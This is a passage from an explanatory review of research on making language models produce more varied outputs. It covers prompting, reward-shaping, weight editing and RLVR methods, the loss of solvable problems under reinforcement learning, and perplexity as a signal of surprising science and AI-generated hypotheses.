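The method takes more computation, because the model has to write several responses even if the user needs only one. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones, and smaller ones sometimes wrote worse under the more complicated instructions. Quality also fell when Zhang and colleagues asked for too many responses at once.

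A plain request for many answers can work as well as verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many correct answers and let the models give up to 100 each time. A prompt that only asked for all the answers covered 92.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o. The original verbalized sampling prompt covered 89.3% with Llama and 77.6% with GPT-4o. Asking for probabilities seems to add nothing for questions like these, where a list can hold every answer.

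Verbalized sampling also doesn't keep track of answers between requests. It can suggest five different names for a heroine in one request and the same five in the next, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues added a running count. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that methods that diversify a small set of answers have a similar problem and start repeating answers long before someone on a long search has seen enough to choose. It proposes changing how the model decodes text instead.

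### Changing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues built their remedy directly from the formula for the optimum. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) sets a threshold for what counts as a good response. In each batch, it finds the good response z that the reference model considers most probable, and gives every other good response y a new reward:

new R(y) = R(z) + β × log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

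If the stock joke is z, the unusual joke gets a bonus of β × log 1,000, or about 6.9β, which is exactly enough to make the two jokes equally probable. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. At the optimum, all good responses are equally probable.

In the test with "1" and "2", many MARA runs learned to give both answers about equally often. In a more realistic test, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on requests from real chatbot users. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning methods. The first column of scores comes from a reward model that was not used in training.

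| Training | Reward | Distinct answers | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, swapped KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The gains in reward are encouraging, but the evidence that variety improved is weak. The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the last row shows a noticeable difference, and diversity of meaning did not improve. The standard methods had also barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so MARA had little to restore. In a drug-design test, MARA raised the number of different high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834, or 4%.

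MARA depends heavily on its threshold. If the reward model scores a nonsense response above the threshold, the bonus for that response grows as its probability falls. At one millionth of z's probability, the bonus would be 13.8β. An ordinary KL penalty would have limited the effect of that error. In addition, MARA can reward only responses sampled in a batch, so a very rare one may never receive its bonus. This limit matters even more in training on problems with checkable answers, where the single correct method may be rare.

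### Changing the weights

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) change a trained model's weights directly, without further training. They give the model contrasting instructions, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and score each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal passing through it. They then slightly scale up the weights that rank near the top for the creative instructions but not for the others. The method needs no examples of creative writing and no reward model.

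The researchers tested six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words as different in meaning as possible, the altered models scored at the 94th percentile of human results on average, compared with the 88th for creative prompting. The share of each model's output taken up by its ten most frequent words fell by about ten percentage points from 25.5%. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best setting for each model on this same task.

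Results from two further tasks are more convincing because the researchers kept the settings from the first one. In these tasks, 720 people rated new uses for everyday objects and ideas for game-show challenges. The responses came from models altered either by CreativityNeuro, which adjusts weights, or by a rival method that adjusts internal signals. CreativityNeuro raised originality by about 0.4 standard deviations on both tasks, while the rival method did not carry over reliably to them. But the uses for objects became less useful, and one of the top-rated suggestions was to hollow out a book and turn it into a giant marimba. Responses from the same model also remained similar to each other, with average similarity falling by only 2.4% for object uses and 5.5% for game-show challenges.

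The alteration lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 3 percentage points. Schapiro and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving weights important for MMLU questions unchanged, but accuracy dropped by another 0.7 points. They conclude that the weights behind varied ideas overlap with those behind factual accuracy, and suggest generating ideas and selecting among them in separate steps. MARA avoids altering a finished model in this way, but it requires a reward model good enough to set the threshold. Both methods require access to the weights, so users of closed models have to rely on prompting.

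## Reinforcement learning on checkable problems and unusual correct solutions

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The program compares a result with the known solution to a mathematics problem, or runs code against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on the outcome of these checks, and developers of reasoning models rely on it heavily. The checks don't depend on how probable a solution is, so an unusual correct solution earns the same reward as a standard one. But the program can only check solutions that the model writes, and the model seldom writes solutions to which it assigns a low probability.

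### How a correct answer earns its reward

In GRPO, one of the standard training methods, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The method then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes an answer's tokens more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, and each wrong answer's advantage is about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

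A rare success therefore has a large effect, but only if it occurs. The chance that a solution with probability p appears at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A solution with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per attempt has a 0.16% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and a 56% chance in 8,192. If the model makes 16 attempts each time it works on the problem, the solution will appear once every 625 times on average.

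Common correct solutions keep earning rewards. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) points out that a token's expected reinforcement is proportional to its current probability, so the most probable token's lead over the others grows. Because probabilities sum to one, a correct solution that is never sampled will tend to become less probable.

This loss would not occur if training reached the optimum under a KL penalty. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, prove that the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is never less than one. With a penalty strength of 0.1, a model that initially solved a problem once in 10,000 attempts would solve it 69% of the time at the optimum. Real training falls short of this because the model learns only from the answers it samples, and each update also changes the probabilities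 of other answers.

### Questions gained and lost

Researchers usually measure what a model can reach with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. An average can hide changes in which problems a model solves, so Wu and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR question by question. They put each question in one of four categories:

- Preservation: both models solve it at least once.
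- Expansion: only the trained model solves it.
- Shrinkage: only the starting model solves it.
- Out of support: neither model solves it.

Their main example was ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for an unusually long time. It started from a small DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason from a larger one, rather than from a base model. Each ProRL model made 8,192 attempts at every mathematics question and 2,048 at each of the others, which covered science, programming, logic and general facts.

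| Trained model | Preservation | Expansion | Shrinkage | Out of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

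Every model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 175 and gained 48, and only 9 of the gains were in mathematics.

Some of these changes would appear without any training. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, a run of 8,192 attempts has only a 63% chance of including a success, so two runs of the same model would often disagree. But the disagreements should be about equally common in both directions. Chance could easily produce a split of 23 to 16, but not one of 175 to 48.

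The losses do not appear when each model gets only one attempt. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, ProRL averaged 45.6% per attempt and its starting model averaged 31.2%. But with 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems and ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. The same reversal occurred on puzzles about counting animals' legs.

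| Attempts per puzzle | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 30% |
| 16 | 16% | 30% |
| 128 | 30% | 30% |
| 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

ProRL solved 30% of the puzzles within two attempts and no more after that, while the starting model kept finding new solutions.

Wu and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to correct reasoning written by other systems. For the AIME 2024 questions that ProRL had lost, the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning rose from 1.70 to 2.12. That increase would make an exact 1,000-token text about 10⁹⁶ times less probable. For the questions gained on OlympiadBench, a much larger set of mathematics problems, the perplexity of Claude's reasoning fell from 1.65 to 1.38.

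In another experiment, the losses grew during training. Wu and colleagues trained ProRL's starting model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and gave it 256 attempts per question. After 30 training steps, the model had gained 13 OlympiadBench questions and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61. DAPO normally has no KL penalty, so the penalty is unlikely to have caused these losses.

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, credit *The Invisible Leash* with a stronger theorem, that RLVR with a KL penalty cannot make a correct answer practical to sample unless it already was under the reference model. The current version of *The Invisible Leash* contains no such theorem and argues that rewards can in principle make rare solutions practical to sample.

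### Learning from worked solutions

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate solutions someone else has written, so the model doesn't have to find them first. Wu and colleagues compared it with DAPO, using the same 7-billion-parameter model, the same problems and 256 attempts per question.

| Test | Fine-tuning, gained / lost | DAPO, gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 5 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
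| AMC 2023 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 |
| MATH500 | 15 / 2 | 6 / 12 |
| Minerva | 28 / 18 | 12 / 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 49 / 25 | 25 / 61 |

On the sixth test, AIME 2024, fine-tuning had no net gain and DAPO had a net gain of one question. DAPO often did better than fine-tuning with few attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and fine-tuning scored 36.0%, but with 256 attempts fine-tuning led 66.9% to 55.2%.

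Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, found a similar pattern in three related 7-billion-parameter models, using 640 attempts per question. Fine-tuning raised pass@k considerably, but subsequent reinforcement learning did not. Each stage made some questions solvable and others unsolvable. Letting a model run code also raised pass@k, although models trained by reinforcement learning still lost their lead as the number of attempts grew.

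### Small models and thousands of attempts

These counts may not apply to the largest current models. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and the two largest lost only about 1% of the questions they had previously solved, compared with about 7% for ProRL-1.5B-v2. The training methods also differed, so size may not be the reason for the difference.

Someone who asks a question once is better off with the trained model. The starting model's extra solutions matter only to users who can make hundreds or thousands of attempts and have a way to recognise a correct one.

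With that many attempts, a model may reach some correct answers by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly produce the right one within 8,192 attempts. If the starting model's guesses vary more than the trained model's, some of its additional correct answers may be lucky. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false positives can affect the results when a model gets many attempts. In a manual check, however, *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* found valid reasoning behind most correct answers.

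The sampling method could also exaggerate the losses. Wu and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a cutoff of 0.95. Suppose a solution depends on a token with a probability of 6%, and a single alternative has the other 94%. Nucleus sampling keeps both tokens. If training raises the alternative to 96%, the cutoff removes the needed token, although its probability has fallen only to 4%. Sampling without a cutoff might recover some of the lost questions.

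The study is also limited because it counts questions rather than methods of solving them. If a model could once prove a result by algebra or by geometry and now uses only algebra, the question still counts as preserved. RLVR could therefore eliminate many unusual solutions without changing any of the four totals.

### Tasks where ProRL stayed ahead

ProRL's developers argued in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Four of them also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*, which confirms large gains on some tasks. One task was to colour a network of 20 points so that no two linked points share a colour. The starting model almost never succeeded on the first attempt, while ProRL succeeded 88% of the time. With 4,096 attempts, the starting model reached 90% and ProRL 100%.

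ProRL also kept its lead on arc_1d, a set of puzzles about rows of digits, by 68% to 57% after 2,048 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task, it led by 49% to 35% even after 16,384 attempts.

Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have made the model better at combining steps it could already do. If a problem has 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it will complete all 20 about once in 1,250 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. The model could therefore start to routinely produce an answer it almost never reached before, without learning any new method.

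ProRL had trained on puzzles of this kind, so it had also learned the required answer format. The researchers corrected for many formatting differences before comparing the models, but they still list format as a possible cause of the gains.

ProRL's developers also periodically replaced the reference model with a more recent one, which may have helped. The KL penalty then measured departures from the newer model, so a solution that had become more common no longer counted as unusual.

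### Sharpening a model without training it

If RLVR mostly shifts probability towards answers that are already likely, it may be possible to get the same benefit without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each whole response to a power α greater than one:

new probability = P(response)^α / Z

Dividing by the total, Z, makes the new probabilities sum to one. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 0.6 but leads to ten continuations, each with an overall probability of 0.06. Opening B has a probability of 0.4 and only one continuation.

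| Opening | Original probability | Each token to the power of 4 | Whole response to the power of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 84% | 0.5% |
| B | 40% | 16% | 99.5% |

Sharpening whole responses favours an opening that leads to a single confident continuation. Calculating Z exactly would require scoring every possible response, so Karan and Du use an approximation. Their program generates a response, regenerates everything after a random point, and then either keeps the new ending or restores the old one. In the simplest version, with α = 4, it always keeps a new ending that is more probable than the old one, and keeps one that is half as probable one time in eight.

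With a single final answer per question, this approach matched and sometimes beat a leading RLVR method, without further training or an answer checker. Karan and Du conclude that a base model's high-probability responses are closely connected with good reasoning. This is a substantial argument for likelihood gates, at least in mathematics and similar subjects.

*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) gives the usual explanation that, among continuations of the same prompt, the more probable ones tend to be correct more often. Zenn and Geiping's results support this for mathematics, but on most other benchmarks they found no such relation among answers to the same question.

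Later work casts doubt on the explanation. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that the approximate methods do not converge to the sharpened distribution and instead act as a search guided by likelihood. Training models to match that distribution more closely produced modest gains that varied between models and sometimes came with abnormal response lengths. Generating several responses and selecting the best worked as well or better, which suggests that the original improvement came from selection.

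Sharpening can also interfere with majority voting. In the example above, suppose all ten continuations of A reach the right answer and B reaches a wrong one. The right answer would normally win with 60% of the vote, but after sharpening it would get only 0.5%. Pass@k can easily fail to show this change because, as *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out, it measures only whether a correct response is still reachable, not how probability is spread over different lines of reasoning.

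*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs two searches at once to limit the loss of alternatives. One sharpens strongly and the other weakly, and they sometimes exchange responses. The sharper search can then move to a good solution that it probably would not have reached alone.

### Which tokens training changes

Training makes whole solutions rarer or more common by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by RLVR. At each position in the trained models' answers, they measured how much training had changed the next-token probabilities. The probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of positions with DAPO and at more than 98% with SimpleRL, a more conservative method.

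Meng and colleagues had the base model solve AIME 2024 problems, but took the token from the trained model wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. With SimpleRL as the trained model, replacing about 38 tokens per answer, or 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the level of the trained model. In the opposite experiment, substituting 29 tokens from the base model was enough to lower the trained model's accuracy to 8%.

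Even where training changed the probabilities a lot, it rarely promoted a token that had been very unlikely under the base model. In these cases, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time with DAPO and over 90% with SimpleRL. That token had a base probability below 1% in only about 5% of these cases with DAPO and in almost none with SimpleRL.

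The base model may still have been unlikely to write the same solutions. If an answer needs 38 particular choices and the base model gives each a probability of 0.3, the model will make all of them about once in 10²⁰ attempts. This exaggerates the difficulty, since other choices may also lead to a correct answer, but a solution made entirely of plausible tokens can still be practically unreachable. Meng and colleagues also caution that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may matter for reasoning, because these promotions were more common in the stronger model.

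Clipping may be one reason unusual correct solutions are rare. This rule in GRPO stops rewarding a token once its probability has grown by a set percentage in one update. With the usual limit of 20%, a token needs at least 35 updates to rise from 0.1% to 50%. DAPO raises the limit to 28%, reducing the minimum to 26 updates. The token must also appear in a successful answer for each of these updates. When smaller models were trained with each limit, the higher one led to more promotions of unlikely tokens.

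Reinforcement learning can also make improbable tokens even less likely. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. They call low-probability uses of these words "reasoning sparks". Pretrained models produce many of them, but training with GRPO gradually eliminates them. When an answer fails, training penalizes all its tokens, including a "wait" that was a sensible attempt to reconsider.

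A general reward for randomness made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" more common in mathematical reasoning, and performance collapsed sooner than under ordinary GRPO.

### Reversing the KL penalty

One proposed remedy changes the KL penalty from the usual reverse KL to forward KL. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's responses, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. Suppose the reference model uses a common method 99.9% of the time and a rare one 0.1%.

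| Trained model's behaviour | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Uses each method half the time | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| Never uses the rare method | 0.001 | Infinite |

Reverse KL heavily penalizes a model for adopting the rare method but barely penalizes it for abandoning that method. With forward KL, the penalty for adopting the method is smaller, and the model cannot abandon it completely.

Deng, Wei and colleagues tested forward KL in a method called RAPO (*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, 2025). The full version also flattens the reference model's probabilities, especially for low-reward answers, to encourage exploration there. The table shows pass@1024 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

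| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| GRPO with reverse KL | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| Forward KL only | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| Full RAPO | 80.9% | 71.4% |

These results are encouraging but inconsistent. Forward KL alone scored highest on one test but below the untrained model on the other. The headline gains take the better variant's score from each column, and each test had only about 30 problems.

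The theoretical argument for RAPO is also weaker than it looks. Deng and colleagues prove that training with a reverse KL penalty cannot give any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model. But ordinary language models give every response some probability, however small. The experiments also used a penalty strength of only 0.001. At that strength, the formula for the optimum multiplies the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one by about 10⁴³⁴, which is enough to make up for almost any low starting probability. The main obstacle must be that training never samples these improbable solutions.

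### Protecting improbable tokens

Huang and colleagues designed Low-probability Regularization (Lp-Reg) to preserve "reasoning sparks." Lp-Reg filters a copy of the model's next-token probabilities, usually using min-p with a setting of 0.02, and rescales those that remain. It then uses a forward KL penalty to keep the model close to this copy.

The penalty applies only when a sampled token was among the least probable 0.5% or 1% in the training batch, passed the filter and appeared in an answer with a negative advantage. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.90, "wait" has 0.03 and "cost" has 0.001. The cutoff is 2% of 0.90, or 0.018, so Lp-Reg protects "wait" but not "cost".

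On five mathematics tests, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with Lp-Reg averaged 60.17%, 2.66 points higher than previous methods. Training remained stable for 3,000 steps, while it collapsed under many methods that control randomness. Average accuracy and stability could both improve without rare solutions becoming more common.

Lp-Reg also applies a likelihood threshold. Its filter relies on the finding that, even among improbable tokens, useful exploratory words are more probable on average than irrelevant ones, but some useful words may be exceptions. In the example above, a token with a probability of 0.015 would get no protection, even if it began a correct and original solution. The story opening "Darth" that Banayeeanzade and colleagues found at rank 35,007 would probably be filtered out too.

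Peng and colleagues instead protect the model's leading alternatives with a method called Candidate-aware Support Preservation (CaSP). After a correct answer, CaSP spreads a small part of a token's credit across the few most probable candidates at that position. After a wrong answer, it increases the penalty on a token only if that token was the most probable candidate.

The second rule addresses a side effect of ordinary penalties. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and the model samples the third in a wrong answer. A penalty lowers the third candidate's score and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities. After one large update, the probabilities might be 90%, 9% and 1%. The second candidate becomes less likely even though the model didn't sample it.

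CaSP makes these changes only at positions where the model is uncertain. The table shows average percentages on six mathematics tests. The larger number of attempts was 256 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 128 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

| Training | 7B, one attempt | 7B, many attempts | 32B, one attempt | 32B, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 76.4 | 29.4 | 75.9 |
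| GRPO | 41.7 | 76.1 | 46.5 | 71.6 |
| CaSP | 43.4 | 80.5 | 49.0 | 76.5 |

CaSP has some of the best results of any remedy because it improved first-attempt accuracy and kept or increased the range of solvable problems. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, however, it reduced the loss without eliminating it. After 128 attempts, the untrained model scored 94.2%, CaSP 92.1% and GRPO 86.8%. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that CaSP cannot directly recover a useful token that ranks below the few it protects.

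### Changing the reference model's probabilities

SAGE, the method Lee and colleagues propose, keeps the usual reverse KL penalty but changes what it compares the trained model with. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a guide function q. If q is 10 for a response, the penalty is calculated as if the reference model gave that response ten times its actual probability.

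The most successful version makes q larger for responses that pass through positions where the model is very uncertain, because several lines of reasoning are often possible there. At any one position, q is the same for every token, so SAGE favours responses with many such positions but does not directly favour an improbable token over a probable one.

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
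| None | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| GRPO with SAGE | 28.4% | 72.9% |

The figures are averages over three mathematics tests. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was often 2 to 6 percentage points for a single attempt on one test. Removing the KL penalty raised the reward during training but lowered test scores, so the penalty seems to limit overfitting. With a model that had already learned long reasoning, SAGE scored 77.4% after 64 attempts, slightly above GRPO's 77.1% but below the 77.8% the model scored before this training.

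Lee and colleagues also looked at the methods used in correct AIME solutions, which question counts don't measure. Proof by contradiction appeared in 0.7% of the starting model's correct solutions, 0.8% of GRPO's and 3.3% of SAGE's, averaged over problems. The keyword search used to identify the proofs may have missed some or counted false matches, but the result is direct evidence that training can make a rare method more common.

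### Larger rewards for rare successes

Developers can also give more weight to problems that a model rarely solves. One approach rewards a group of k attempts if at least one is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a small increase in p raises the group's chance of success at a rate of

k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

With k = 16, this is about 13.8 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time and 0.0005 for one it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on the harder problem. Peng and colleagues tested a method of this kind on the 7-billion-parameter model. The method scored higher than GRPO with 256 attempts (80.1% versus 76.1%) but lower with one attempt (39.8% versus 41.7%).

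This helps with rarely solved problems, but not with unusual solutions to problems that the model already solves. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct, 11 by a standard method and 1 by an unusual method. GRPO gives all 12 the same advantage, so the standard method gets eleven times as much reinforcement. Dividing the reward equally between the two methods would correct this imbalance, but the checking program would have to detect when two solutions use the same method.

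Even then, the unusual solution has to appear among the 16 answers. Peng and colleagues object that methods that reweight whole responses improve selection among the sampled responses without explicitly encouraging new ones. A worked solution from another source can teach a model a method it would never have sampled, but only if someone has already found that solution.

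## Improbable research ideas and scientific breakthroughs

A checking program can reward a right answer only if somebody has worked out how to recognise one. Nobody has done this for most research, so scientists choose which ideas to pursue partly by how plausible they seem. This has sometimes led them to doubt or reject correct ideas at first, including continental drift and the role of a bacterium in peptic ulcers. A language model learns its probabilities from existing text, so there is reason to expect that it would also assign low probabilities to ideas like these.

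### The perplexity of two million papers

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) used five open models to score the abstracts of more than two million papers. Each model scored only papers published after its training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. One abstract about how liquids turn into glass proposed a "distortions-sensitive" analysis. Llama-3-8B gave the token "distort" a probability of about two in a million at that point.

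One test of whether perplexity tracks scientific surprise used papers that 11 scientists were asked to nominate as surprising or unsurprising. It also used 33 papers from three lists of notable science in 2024. The table gives average perplexities under Llama-3-8B and the share of all papers that scored above each average.

| Papers | Average perplexity | Papers scoring higher |
|---|---|---|
| Nominated as surprising | 13.20 | 13.7% |
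| *Nature*'s 10 | 12.25 | 17.8% |
| *Chemical & Engineering News* findings | 12.19 | 18.1% |
| Retracted papers | 11.99 | – |
| *Physics World* breakthroughs | 11.02 | 25.0% |
| Nominated as unsurprising | 9.63 | 36.0% |
| All papers in the natural and social sciences | 9.19 | – |

Acclaimed papers had clearly higher average perplexity than ordinary ones, but so did the 354 papers that journals later retracted. The retracted papers' average falls among those of the three lists, so high perplexity alone isn't enough to distinguish a breakthrough from a paper that should not have been published.

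Some of the perplexity could come from wording rather than ideas. Zhang and Evans replaced up to ten words with synonyms in each of 1,000 abstracts, and the perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation. This only partly addresses the concern, because swapping synonyms doesn't change the grammar, and the tests on African American Language showed that unusual grammar can raise perplexity considerably.

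The link with reviewers' opinions was much weaker. Among 8,005 conference papers with public reviews, the gap between a paper's highest and lowest ratings widened as perplexity rose, but the difference between the fifth of papers with the highest perplexity and the fifth with the lowest was significant with only two of four models. Reviewers of the highest-perplexity papers also wrote "perhaps" and "might" more often. The average rating rose with perplexity, but the correlation was as low as 0.03, which would explain about 0.1% of the variation in ratings and is too weak to predict how reviewers will rate a particular paper.

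Perplexing papers were more common in both the most and the least prestigious journals. Zhang and Evans measured prestige by impact factor, the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers. Each odds ratio in the table is the factor by which the odds of an outcome change when perplexity rises about 2.7-fold (assuming they used natural logarithms).

| Journal's impact factor | Natural and social sciences | Arts and humanities |
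|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | At least 1.72 | At most 0.32 |
| Bottom 5% | At least 1.65 | At least 3.55 |

Few papers differ by that much. The *Nature*'s 10 papers had a perplexity about a third higher than average. Papers with perplexity that much higher have about 17% higher odds of appearing in a top journal and about 15% higher odds of appearing in a bottom one. In the humanities, their odds are about 28% lower for a top journal and about 44% higher for a bottom one.

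Zhang and Evans conclude that the sciences reward surprise but the humanities don't. The humanities result may be weaker evidence of scholars' taste than they suggest, because impact factors leave out much of what matters in fields where people publish books.

The evidence also does not fully support the claim about "transformative impact". The papers in the citation analysis appeared after March 2023, too recently to show lasting influence. So far, within the most prestigious science journals, the more perplexing papers have received fewer citations (a correlation of −0.12 or stronger). They have drawn relatively more citations from other disciplines, which Zhang and Evans take as a sign of later influence.

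### What a perplexity cutoff would remove

A filter that dropped the third of these science papers with the highest perplexity, as some web filters do with pages, would remove a paper with the average perplexity of the surprising nominations or of any of the three lists of notable science. It would keep a paper with the average perplexity of the unsurprising nominations. Zhang and Evans did not test such a filter, so this is an inference from the averages they reported. Those averages don't establish how many acclaimed papers the filter would remove.

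The filter would be a poor way to remove bad science. Even if it caught every retracted paper, these would make up fewer than one in 1,600 of the roughly 595,000 papers it removed. But all these papers had already passed an editor. A raw web crawl contains far more junk, so a perplexity cutoff could do more good there for the same loss of good text.

Zhang and Evans propose that funders do the opposite and treat high perplexity as an early sign of a possible breakthrough. They point out that research backed by DARPA, the US defence agency for risky projects, tends to have high perplexity, while research backed by the National Institutes of Health tends to have low perplexity. Biomedical abstracts often follow a fixed format, which may explain part of this difference.

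*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Evans co-wrote, tested whether perplexity could pick the more novel of two AI-written hypotheses, as judged by a scientist who knew the topic. Perplexity did little better than chance. This is compatible with the earlier result, because hypotheses that models write for the same problem probably differ less than abstracts from across science. But it suggests that perplexity is a poor tool for choosing among a model's own ideas.

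### Which hypotheses models propose

Bao and colleagues ran the largest survey yet of scientists' opinions of AI-generated hypotheses. They started with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each one, a model extracted the scientific puzzle and its background but left out the authors' own hypothesis. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses, and the researchers sent each paper's authors five hypotheses that differed in meaning. In all, 6,749 scientists rated the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they were to adopt them.

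Models without a reasoning mode produced the narrowest range of hypotheses, and different models gave similar answers to the same puzzle. Stories and jokes written by models show a similar sameness, which researchers attribute partly to preference training. Reasoning models covered a wider range and differed more from one another. The survey could not establish whether their range was wider or narrower than the scientists'.

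Every model proposed null hypotheses less often than the scientists did. A null hypothesis states that there is no effect or relationship, for example that a popular supplement does not improve sleep. Even scientists propose them infrequently, and journals publish few null results, so models are trained on little such text. Bao and colleagues think this is the likely cause. If so, null hypotheses are a clear example of valid answers that are improbable because people seldom write them down. Giving models live web access hardly helped, presumably because the web also contains few null hypotheses.

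Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null claims had been falling, then rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing is consistent with language models suppressing null claims, but other changes in publishing during the same years could also explain the rise.

### What scientists prefer

The scientists favoured probable ideas. Their willingness to adopt an AI hypothesis rose by 0.31 points for each extra point it scored for its probability of being true, compared with 0.12 for novelty and 0.13 for feasibility. A hypothesis would therefore need about 2.6 more points for novelty to make up for one less for probability. This preference was strongest in biology and medicine, where failed experiments are expensive.

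The probability that a language model computes is how likely a piece of text is, which is different from a scientist's estimate of how likely a hypothesis is to be true. Other things being equal, scientists can reasonably prefer hypotheses that are likely to be true.

The preference for familiar ideas is more worrying. Scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even after Bao and colleagues controlled for all three quality ratings. The scientists rated these hypotheses as less novel but more probable. Some of the higher probability ratings may be justified, because they had often just tested a similar hypothesis and knew how it turned out. But training a model on such ratings could easily teach it to agree with the raters.

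### Connecting papers and replacing parts

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the kinds of ideas that people and models produce. They took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, and for each one identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked each to propose a new idea. Another model then sorted the human and AI ideas into categories.

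| Kind of idea | Human papers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by a need to connect separate work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Main method is to combine or unify approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |

In a closer look at two of the models, "integrate" was the main action in 34% of AI ideas and 2% of human ones. People more often proposed replacing a specific part of an existing method (9% of human ideas, 1% of AI ideas). Two models from different companies also produced ideas more similar to each other than to the human idea for the same paper.

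The task may exaggerate the difference between the AI and human ideas. Someone given half a dozen papers and asked for a new idea will naturally look for connections between them, although the result held when Chen and colleagues reworded the prompt. The human ideas had also survived months of work and peer review, whereas the AI ideas were first attempts. A fairer comparison would include the ideas the human researchers abandoned.

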